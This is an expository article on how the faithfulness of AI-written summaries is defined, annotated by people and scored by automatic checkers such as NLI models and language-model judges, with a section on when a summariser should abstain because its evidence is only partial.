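# Measuring whether summaries are faithful, and when a summariser should abstain on partial evidence

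## What it means for a summary to be supported, and for a summariser to abstain

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten one or more texts, called the source, while keeping the main content. A summary is faithful to the degree that the source supports its claims, and much of the research on summarisation concerns how to measure this. When the source covers only part of what the user asked about, the summariser (the system that writes the summary) can abstain, which means declining to summarise or answer, either altogether or for the parts that the source does not cover.

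### How a language model writes a summary

Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source. Abstractive summarisers write new sentences, which lets them paraphrase and generalise but also introduce content with no basis in the source, as Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) note in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*. Large language models normally summarise abstractively. The model takes in the source and the user's instruction as one stretch of text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete.

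Both the source and the model's training shape those probabilities, and the procedure doesn't label which of the two a word came from. The model predicts probable tokens and doesn't aim at accuracy directly, so its output is accurate only to the extent that the probable continuation is also the right one (Cossio, 2025, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*).

Training on summaries can make this worse. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that the usual training objective rewards a system for reproducing a human-written summary word by word, whether or not the article supports those words. Journalists include facts they know that aren't in the article. One BBC article in their data describes how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but never gives the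 year of the election. The journalist's one-sentence summary and one by a pretrained language model both give the year as 2016, which is correct but could not have come from the article. Because a human summary may itself go beyond the source, resemblance to one is poor evidence of faithfulness.

### Claims and support

A claim is the smallest statement in a summary that someone can check on its own. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines "on its own" through the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was uttered. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader does not know who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because the reader does not know what past time it refers to. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was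 released" passes because it supplies both.

Rashkin and colleagues test whether a source supports such a sentence by putting "According to" and the source in front of it and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. Under this test, a source supports what it implies as well as what it states. For example, if a source says that Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968, it supports the sentence "he was 25 when the album came out", even though it doesn't give his age. Maynez and colleagues likewise don't count paraphrases or inferences from the document as errors.

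It is not always clear whether a source implies a claim, though. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the source does not say that these three films make up the trilogy, and checkers differ in whether they supply that knowledge without noticing. Wording that is slightly too strong creates another kind of borderline case. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, treats a statement as unsupported if it turns "may" into "will" or "most" into "all", but accepts a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

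Splitting a summary into claims can introduce errors. The current practice is to have a language model do it. *MaxIM* (2026), for instance, instructs the model to write complete sentences that each express a single fact, using nouns instead of pronouns and leaving nothing out. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes how finely to split a summary as under-specified, and adds that rewriting a claim too heavily to make it stand alone can make it impossible to verify.

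### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it agrees with the world. A summary that repeats a newspaper's misprinted date is faithful but wrong, while one that silently corrects the date is right but unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage says that water has a smell, so the statement that water is odourless is unfaithful even though it is common knowledge.

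There is a practical reason to judge a summary only against its source, though doing so can look perverse. Checking faithfulness requires only the summary and the source, whereas checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, observe can be hard to define and even controversial. Rashkin and colleagues accordingly take the source as the reference without judging truth, and leave the source's trustworthiness to a separate assessment.

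Writers often blur the distinction by using "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. In research on text generation, the word first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and it was later applied to any fluent falsehood. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and argues that every use of the word presupposes a reference world, which fixes what counts as true, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Its example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. In summarisation the source is the reference world and no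 outside knowledge overrides it, so a hallucination rate here means the share of claims, sentences or whole summaries that a checker finds unsupported. The choice of unit matters a great deal, as the example below shows.

### Contradictions and additions

Unsupported claims are either intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, or extrinsic errors, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made these terms standard and gives an example of each. In the intrinsic example, an article says that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary puts the approval in 2021. In the extrinsic example, an article says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, and the summary reports that China has already started clinical trials. This may well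 be true, but the article does not mention China's trials.

Older and newer papers draw the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. One system in their examples called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They class this error as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, and the system combined them wrongly. But the article does not deny that Khan once held the office, so the same phrase would be extrinsic under the wording of Ji and colleagues. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, reserves "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and calls everything that contradicts or lacks support in the input "intrinsic". This includes invented details in a summary, which most of the summarisation literature calls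 extrinsic.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues thought it should not if it improves the summary, because people naturally bring background knowledge to a summary, and a good sports report shows that its writer understands the game. Ji and colleagues accept that such additions can be informative, but report that most of the literature treats them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. Mohammadi counts an added claim as an error even when it is true, for what seems the better reason, which is that readers cannot tell which sentences came from the source and which were added. True and false additions also look the same, and the model writes both by the same process. "Unsupported" therefore includes true additions, and whether some are harmless enough to tolerate is a separate question for after they have been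 found.

### A worked example

Take an invented newspaper article. The council of a town called Eastmere has voted by seven to four to replace the lead pipes under Mill Street. Work will begin in March, last about six weeks and cost £400,000, half of which the county will pay. Mill Street will close to cars, buses will go by Station Road instead, and the shops will stay open. A summariser produces this:

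*Eastmere's council has voted seven to four to replace the lead pipes under Mill Street. The work will start in March, last about six weeks and cost £400,000, of which the county will pay £200,000. The street will close to cars and the buses will stop running, but the shops will stay open. Lead is poisonous.*

The summary makes ten claims: the decision, the vote, the start, the duration, the cost, the county's share, the closure to cars, the buses, the shops and the poison (lead). The article supports eight. It does not give the figure of £200,000, but readers can easily infer it as half of £400,000. The claim about the buses contradicts the article, so it is intrinsic. The claim about lead is true but appears nowhere in the article, so it is extrinsic.

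The summary scores 0.8 by claim, because 8 of its 10 claims are supported. It scores 0.5 by sentence, because two of its four sentences contain a problem, and 0 as a whole, because it contains unsupported claims. The corresponding hallucination rates are 20%, 50% and 100%.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe the difference as one of aggregation. Each unit gets a 1 if the source supports it and a 0 if not. The average of these labels gives partial credit, while the minimum gives the strict rule, under which one unsupported unit makes the whole summary unfaithful. Rashkin and colleagues also apply the strict rule. This rule penalises longer summaries even when their writers are equally careful. If every claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a summary of ten claims is entirely faithful with probability 0.98¹⁰, about 82%, and one of thirty claims with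 probability 0.98³⁰, about 55%.

Smaller conventions also change the score. A splitter that treated "the pipes under Mill Street are lead" as a separate fact would find eleven claims and give 9/11, or 0.82. *WinSyn* (2026) uses a judge (a language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a text) and tells it to give half a point for partial support and to accept statements of common knowledge. The sentence about lead would then probably pass, making the score 0.9. None of these scores reflects that the error about the buses could leave someone without a way to get to work, while the remark about lead would hardly trouble anyone.

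### Three meanings of "coverage"

A summary that said only "Eastmere's council has voted to replace some pipes" would score a perfect 1 for faithfulness but be nearly useless, because it leaves out important source content. This fault is called omission, and its opposite is usually called coverage. "Coverage" has two other meanings in neighbouring fields, and all three are relevant to a summariser with incomplete evidence.

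Content coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary conveys. If the Eastmere article makes five important points and the summary includes four, content coverage is 80%.

Evidence coverage is the share of the evidence needed for a task that the summariser has. If a resident wants a summary of four council meetings and the summariser has the minutes of three, coverage is 75%, counting the meetings equally. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of AI agents that look things up in stored records, calls this "retrieval coverage" and separates cases where it is complete, partial or missing.

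The answer rate is the share of requests that the system answers. Researchers who study selective prediction, in which a system may decline to predict, call this "coverage". *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the expected value of a selection function *g*(*x*), which is 1 when the system answers an input *x* and 0 when it abstains.

The answer rate is paired with selective risk, the error rate among the requests the system answered. If 8 of those 160 answers are wrong, selective risk is 8/160, or 5%. A system usually controls both with a threshold. It scores each request and answers only when the score is high enough. Developers choose the threshold before deployment using a calibration set, which contains examples whose correct labels they already know. Raising the threshold tends to lower selective risk, but the system then answers fewer requests.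 For a summariser, someone must first decide whether a summary counts as wrong if it has any unsupported claim or only if more than some share of its claims are unsupported, so the choice of unit matters here too.

### What a summariser can do with partial evidence

In the earlier example, the resident wants to know what the council decided at four meetings, but the summariser has minutes from only three. It can answer as if it had minutes from all four. It can also summarise the three meetings and say that it has no minutes for the fourth, or it can refuse to answer.

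When the record of one meeting is missing, a model that answers in full may invent a decision for that meeting or fill the gap from its training knowledge. A check against the source would then catch an unsupported claim. But the model may also write an accurate account of the three meetings it does have under the heading "What the council decided this year". Every claim in the body is supported, but the reader is misled about how much the account covers. A faithfulness score compares the summary only with the evidence the model received, so it doesn't reflect the missing meeting unless the checker also treats the heading as a claim.

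The middle course is a form of partial abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum on which a system can return its output, withhold it or do something in between. It counts a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Under Mohammadi's scheme, that reply would count as an unsupported claim, because a hedge does not cancel what follows it. The stricter reading seems right for summaries, because a reader who wants to know what the council decided will remember the guess.

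Mohammadi's scheme treats each part of a request separately, so a reply can be right to answer one part and right to withhold an answer to another. It accepts silence about a gap as withholding. This works when the user has asked explicit questions and can see that one went unanswered. The reader of a summary often has no such list and may take silence about a meeting to mean that nothing happened there, so stating the gap is more important in a summary than in an answer.

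Systems also refuse for reasons unrelated to evidence. Wen and colleagues distinguish three reasons for abstaining: nobody could answer the query from the available context, the model is not confident enough in its output, or the request conflicts with human values, for instance because a reply could compromise someone's safety or privacy. Mohammadi records safety and policy refusals separately from the withholding of unsupported content, because otherwise a model that refused more would look more careful with its evidence. A total refusal avoids every unsupported claim about the council, but it also leaves out the three sets of decisions that the summariser could have reported accurately to the resident.

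## How people mark unsupported content

To score a summary for faithfulness, researchers recruit annotators to read it beside its source and label the parts the source doesn't support. Researchers use these labels to calculate summarisers' error rates, and as the correct answers when testing automatic checkers, so a mistake in the labels affects both.

Researchers typically start by choosing a unit to label, which may be a span of words, a claim, a sentence or a whole summary. They then write a guideline that defines the labels, have several annotators label the same material, and measure how much the annotators agree.

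### The BBC study of 2020

Later work borrows much of its design and vocabulary from Maynez and colleagues. They took 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four by neural systems and one by the article's journalist. Three annotators, trained through two pilot studies, judged each of the 2,500 summaries. The researchers told them to ignore the summary's quality, mark every span that the article did not support, and label each one as intrinsic or extrinsic.

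A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained unsupported content by this rule, as did 77% of the journalists' own. The journalists' figure is high mostly because each of their "summaries" was the opening sentence of the news story, which the dataset separates from the rest. Any fact that appeared only in that sentence was therefore unsupported by the remaining text.

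In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the unsupported summaries were true. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and only another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. This round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries, or 93%, whereas counting only those that every annotator marked gives an average of about 77%. Apparently one annotator's mark was enough to send a summary to this round. If so, combining the same annotators' marks by a different rule changed the hallucination rate by about 16 percentage points.

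### Spans, sentences and degrees of support

Span labels keep the most detail, so researchers can later convert them into labels for sentences or summaries but can't do the reverse. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a large collection of span-labelled responses from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model as its source. It has about 18,000 annotated responses from question answering, news summarisation and writing text from structured data, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

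Annotators gave each span in *RAGTruth* one of four types. A "conflict" departs from the source and "baseless information" adds to it, and each can be evident or subtle. An evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelt name, is easy to check. A subtle conflict replaces a term with one that has different implications or severity. Some researchers who use the data ignore these types. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, counts a response as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span of any type, so a misspelt name counts the same as an invented event.

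A yes-or-no label for a whole sentence is also awkward when the source supports only half of it. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) used grades instead in *Where did you get that?*, a study of attribution, which links each summary sentence to the source sentences behind it. In their main task, an automatic method picked three source sentences, and annotators decided whether these gave full, partial or no support, or whether the case was unclear. In one example from the guideline, a summary sentence lists poaching, habitat destruction, illegal fishing and pollution as threats to sea turtles. The three source sentences cover everything except illegal fishing, so the right label is partial support. The grades apply only to the three chosen sentences, so "no support" may just mean that the method picked the wrong ones.

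Annotators also had to say whether any sentence they chose refuted the summary. In one example from the guideline, the summary reports arrests for poaching in Malaysia while the source sentence describes penalties for poaching in Mexico. B and colleagues class this as a refutation, but add that the opposite answer would also be acceptable and ask annotators to use their judgement. Annotators' judgements varied widely; in one set of 60 pairings, one annotator recorded twelve refutations, another recorded two and the third recorded none. The labelling tool also preset the answer to "no", so anyone who overlooked the question would have recorded no refutations.

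### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly answer "supported" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items the annotators agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would be expected to agree on by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

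Suppose two annotators label 100 claims. Each marks 10 as unsupported, but they have only 5 of those in common. They agree on 5 unsupported claims and 85 supported ones, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90. By chance, both would say "supported" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and "unsupported" with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which researchers usually call moderate. If each annotator had instead marked 50 claims as unsupported, with 45 in common, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

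Summarisation looks more like the first case, where most claims are supported and the annotators' task is to find the few that aren't. Two annotators can therefore agree on 90% of claims even though each missed half of the unsupported claims the other flagged. For larger groups of annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance agreement.

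### FaithBench

Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* from summaries that automatic detectors find hard to judge, because they thought human effort was wasted on errors that software already catches. They started with the company Vectara's public leaderboard, which holds summaries of the same passages by dozens of models, and kept ten models from eight families, mostly small, cheap ones current in 2024. They called a summary "challenging" if five popular detectors disagreed about it, and kept the 115 passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging.

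A pilot run then showed that the annotators didn't know the European sports terms in many passages, and that some passages contradicted themselves. The researchers removed these passages, and later others that contained stray captions or advertisements, which left 75 passages with ten summaries each.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries, with at least two assigned to each. They marked every suspect span and gave it one of three labels. "Unwanted" covers contradictions, as well as additions that are neither factual nor inferable from the passage. For example, changing "Penguins cannot fly" to "No birds can fly" is unwanted. "Benign" covers additions that are supported by world knowledge, common sense or reasoning and that a reader would accept, such as writing "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden". "Questionable"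 covers spans that different people would classify differently, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. A summary with no marked spans is "consistent". Any other summary takes the most severe label among its spans, in the order unwanted, questionable, benign.

The annotators first worked alone, and Krippendorff's alpha in that round was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences and were encouraged to keep their original labels if they were confident. After discussion, alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted classes, and 0.582 when questionable was added as a third class and benign was merged with consistent. Discussion is a good way to catch errors that one person overlooked, but the final figures don't measure how well two people would agree with only the guideline.

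The rates depend heavily on which labels count as errors. This table gives the share of summaries counted as hallucinated for four of the ten models, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Questionable added | Benign also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
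| Mistral-7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth to seventh when benign additions count as errors, because the worst fault in 21% of its summaries was a benign one. With "unsupported" defined to include true additions, the last column is the relevant one. Its figures are probably still a little high, since an ordinary listener would take the passage to imply some of the benign spans. One example is the claim that Tesla makes the Model S, inferred from a sentence about the price of "Tesla's Model S".

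These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary text. Suppose detectors agree on 900 of 1,000 summaries, of which 2% are unfaithful, and disagree on the other 100, of which half are unfaithful. The true rate is 6.8%, but a benchmark made only from the disputed 100 would show 50%. The real selection also raises the rate, but it was less extreme because each passage could bring in up to three undisputed summaries. Some leaderboard passages were also written to induce errors. One describes a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o reported that the song was on the album. Bao and colleagues warn that the rankings may not hold for all summaries, and their selection method partly explains the low accuracy of automatic detectors on this set.

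### Readers who already know the book

The *FaithBench* passages have a median length of 184 words, so an annotator can reread one in a minute, but reading a novel takes days. To avoid paying for that time, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people for *FABLES* who had already read the books for pleasure. They asked for recent books, and nearly all of the 26 came out in 2023 or 2024. Famous novels would have made recruitment easier, but the models had probably been trained on those novels and on summaries of them.

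Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, gave their reasons and quoted evidence where they could. Even with a searchable copy of the text, the work took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, for a total of $5,200. Readers spent more than five minutes on each claim on average, not counting the time it took to read the book.

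Much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. A claim about a theme or a character's state of mind may rest on scattered hints, and one reader said that an accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. Short quotations also tend to contain "she" where the claim has a name, so someone who hasn't read the book often can't use them to check the label.

Second opinions are equally hard to get, because they require another person who has read the same novel. Kim and colleagues got them for two books, and the two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims. The kappa was 0.621, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 77%. The researchers also compared each reader's first and last summaries for five books and found 46 claims that recurred in different words, all of which had received the same label both times. This shows that individual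 readers were consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, because a reader who misremembers a plot will misremember it the same way each time.

### Where careful annotators still disagree

In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) had six native speakers label every sentence of 390 summaries, which makes it unusually easy to see how annotators disagreed. Three models wrote the summaries from 130 articles from the BBC's Japanese service. The researchers restored the headline and opening paragraph to each source, which avoids the problem with the journalists' summaries in the 2020 study. They also used GPT-4o to pick articles with at least one suspect summary, so this dataset doesn't give natural error rates either.

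For 270 of the summaries, annotators could revise their labels after seeing how the others had voted. Agreement on whether a sentence was faithful (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.51 for these summaries and 0.39 for the 120 labelled without review. Of the 1,938 sentences, 149 had an objection from exactly one of the six annotators. Tanaka and colleagues left these unresolved instead of taking the majority label, which seems wise because faithfulness errors are easy to overlook and the lone objector may be the only one who noticed the error.

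Annotators sometimes disagree because the labels don't fit the error. One article reports that Americans have flown into space from American soil for the first time in nine years, and the summary leaves out "from American soil". The omission makes the sentence wrong, but the summary neither combines facts wrongly nor adds anything, and the six annotators split their votes across all four labels. One of those labels, "paraphrase error", covers rewording that shifts the meaning, as when "suggested" becomes "warned". Tanaka and colleagues don't count paraphrase errors as hallucination, although a strict reader would call the stronger wording unsupported.

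More often, annotators disagree because they know different things. Another summary in the Japanese set replaces Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, with WeChat, a messaging app. Two annotators called this a paraphrase error, two called it extrinsic and two saw nothing wrong. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that says Jack Nicklaus won a sixth green jacket and a summary that says he won the Masters six times. Readers who know that the jacket is the prize for winning the Masters will find the summary fully supported, but others can't confirm it from the article.

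Ding and colleagues propose a separate label, "Out-Dependent", for summary sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge, so the label no longer depends on what they personally knew. The researchers used documents from *FaithBench*, discarded the old labels and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. Of the 2,044 sentences, about 15% were unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. The hallucination rate by sentence is therefore about 15% if outside knowledge is allowed and 24% if it is not.

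Relabelling also turned up mistakes that had looked like differences of opinion. One summary says the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. Some *FaithBench* annotators labelled this "questionable" and one labelled it "benign". But the record in the article was for five holes-in-one by all players that day, so the claim is wrong.

Fewer than 1% of the sentences were ambiguous in their wording, and neither more knowledge nor closer reading would resolve the ambiguity. In one article, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which the summary gives as Syrian airspace. Whether that contradicts the article depends on whose airspace "its" refers to. Ding and colleagues recorded both readings.

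## How automatic checkers test a summary against its source

Human annotation is too expensive to repeat for every new summariser, let alone every summary, so researchers and companies use automatic checkers. These score how well a source supports its summary, and a summary counts as faithful if its score reaches a set threshold.

ROUGE, the traditional measure of summary quality, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. It doesn't measure whether the source supports the summary. A summary that repeats nearly all of the reference's wording scores well even if it gets a number wrong, and a faithful summary scores badly if it uses other words or picks other facts.

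Most checkers that compare a summary directly with its source are either small models trained to recognise whether one text supports another or general-purpose language models used as judges.

### Entailment checkers

One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first has to accept the second. Natural language inference (NLI) models take a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In a faithfulness check, the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis.

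NLI models mostly learn from pairs of short texts, so they perform poorly when comparing a whole article with a whole summary. SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) splits both texts into sentences and scores every source sentence against every summary sentence. For each summary sentence, it keeps only the highest score, because one supporting sentence is enough. It then combines these scores into a single score for the summary.

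This table shows invented scores for three sentences from the Eastmere article and two from a summary of it.

| Source sentence | "The council voted to replace the pipes." | "The buses will stop running." |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted by seven to four to replace the lead pipes under Mill Street. | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Work will begin in March and last about six weeks. | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Mill Street will close to cars, and buses will go by Station Road instead. | 0.04 | 0.30 |

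The best matches are 0.92 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.61, so the summary passes a threshold of 0.5 even though the article contradicts the sentence about the buses. A checker that uses the minimum, 0.30, fails the summary. A single low score also lowers the mean less in a longer summary. For example, nine sentences at 0.92 and one at 0.30 average 0.86. With the minimum, however, one misjudged sentence is enough to fail a long, entirely faithful summary.

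A checker that uses only the best-matching source sentence can miss evidence that is split between two sentences. If a source gives George Harrison's date of birth in one sentence and his album's release date in another, neither sentence alone entails that he was 25 when the album came out. Pronouns are also a problem, because "It will cost £400,000" doesn't specify what "it" is when the sentence is checked on its own.

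AlignScore, from 2023, compares each summary sentence with chunks of the source that are longer than a sentence, which gives the model more context. It also learned from a much wider range of material than ordinary NLI models. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts AlignScore's training data at 4.7 million examples from seven tasks.

Few of those examples resemble the mistakes that language models make in summaries, and labelling real mistakes is slow. MiniCheck (2024) instead trained its checker on unsupported claims written by GPT-4. A later version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned from 35,000 examples written by another large model, Llama-3.1-405B. That is less than 1% of AlignScore's training data, but MiniCheck did better in the tests by Si and colleagues, so the quality of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

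Vectara, the company whose leaderboard supplied the *FaithBench* passages, uses its own checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The open version has only 110 million parameters and needs little enough compute to score summaries by more than 130 models. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the training data included part of *RAGTruth*.

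### What truncating the source costs

Small models accept only a limited amount of text, and a simple way to fit a long article is to cut off the end. The checker then treats a claim as unsupported if its evidence comes after the cut.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 2,000 test items from HaluEval, a dataset for which ChatGPT was instructed to write plausible but wrong summaries. The source articles had a median length of 3,458 characters, and the first set-up gave the NLI model only the first 800, leaving out about three quarters of a typical article.

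The table reports each checker's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen unfaithful summary as more suspect than a randomly chosen faithful one.

| What the NLI model sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Whole source in chunks, minimum over summary sentences | 0.633 |
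| Whole source in chunks, mean over summary sentences | 0.683 |

Giving the model more of the source helps up to a point. At 3,200 characters, the input usually exceeds the 512 tokens the model is configured to handle, and the model's judgements get worse. Splitting the source into 800-character chunks and keeping the best match, as SummaC does with sentences, avoids the limit but takes about twenty times as many model calls.

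The mean ranked summaries better than the minimum in this test, probably because it smooths out the NLI model's mistakes. Even so, an AUC of 0.683 is poor. Using the same model without chunking, Faujdar and Kadvani got an AUC of 0.795 on short answers to questions. The wrong summaries in HaluEval are harder to catch because they contain small changes within long, otherwise faithful text.

### Language models as judges

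A language model can judge a summary without special training, given an instruction such as "check whether the article supports this summary". Current models can read an entire article at once, so they can also combine evidence from different paragraphs.

Some methods ask for one verdict on the whole summary. RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for systems that look up documents before answering, works claim by claim. One prompt breaks the text into claims, and another asks whether the source supports each of them. The score is then:

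faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

This is the calculation that gave the Eastmere summary 0.8, except that a judge can make mistakes. The same formula can measure something else if the judge's instructions change. For instance, the judge in *HalluScan* (2026) checks each claim against the supplied context and general knowledge, so it would probably accept true claims that are missing from the source.

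Checking claims separately shows the reader where the problem is, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently of one another. It will reject at least one claim in about 26% of faithful ten-claim summaries (1 − 0.97¹⁰). These errors hardly affect the average score, but they matter a great deal if one rejected claim fails the summary.

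Splitting a summary into claims seems to help small checkers more than large ones. In the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, the larger version of AlignScore averaged 65.2% balanced accuracy on separate claims and 58.3% on whole summaries (the next section explains the measure). GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, with 77.4% using the best prompt for them and 73.0% using a RAGAS prompt on claims. Those prompts differed in more than the splitting, so the GPT-4o gap may not come from splitting alone. Si and colleagues kept everything else the same, split their test claims into smaller facts with GPT-4.1, and found that no checker's score changed by more than 0.6 points. However, their test items were already claims, so splitting had less room to help.

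### How often checkers agree with people

Plain accuracy is misleading for comparing checkers when most summaries are faithful. If 5% of summaries are unfaithful, a program that approves everything is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of unfaithful summaries that the checker flags and the share of faithful ones that it passes. The program that approves everything flags 0% of the unfaithful summaries and passes 100% of the faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

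The F1 score, another common measure, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful summaries caught. A useless checker can also get a high F1. In the study by Faujdar and Kadvani, BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, had the highest F1 on summaries because it flagged almost every summary as unfaithful. Its AUC was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing.

Tamber and colleagues compared seven trained checkers and six language models on four datasets with human labels. One dataset, AggreFact, contains summaries by systems that predate ChatGPT. The others are the summaries in *RAGTruth*, the meeting summaries in TofuEval, and *FaithBench*. The table gives the balanced accuracy in percent for six of the set-ups.

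| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large), by claim | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck (7B), whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, RAGAS prompt, by claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
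| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

The last row has the best average of any set-up in the study. All the study's language models worked "zero-shot", with no labelled examples in their prompts. At a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, the two error rates average 22.6%, so the best of these judges still got more than one case in five wrong when faithful and unfaithful summaries counted equally.

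The checkers' ranking changes from column to column. MiniCheck comes close to GPT-4o on meetings but does little better than guessing on *FaithBench*. Some of the *FaithBench* figures are unfairly low because *FaithBench* selected its passages based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM and GPT-4o.

### Showing the judge human annotations

Tamber and colleagues improved the *FaithBench* result with a method called FaithJudge. To check one of the ten summaries of a passage, FaithJudge puts the other nine in the prompt, along with the spans that annotators marked, the labels they chose and the relevant parts of the source. This gives the judge model examples of the mistakes this passage tends to cause and of what people did and didn't count as a mistake.

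With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% with the best zero-shot prompt to 84.0% with FaithJudge. Annotators had labelled 396 summaries "unwanted", meaning they contained contradictions or false or unfounded additions, and FaithJudge flagged 322 of them (81.3%). It passed 176 of the 203 summaries in which annotators had found no fault (86.7%). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates.

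This calculation leaves out the 84 summaries whose worst fault was a "benign" addition, one that is true but missing from the passage. FaithJudge passed 50 of them. If these summaries count as unfaithful, as the definition of "unsupported" requires, FaithJudge catches only 356 of 480 unfaithful summaries and its balanced accuracy falls to about 80%.

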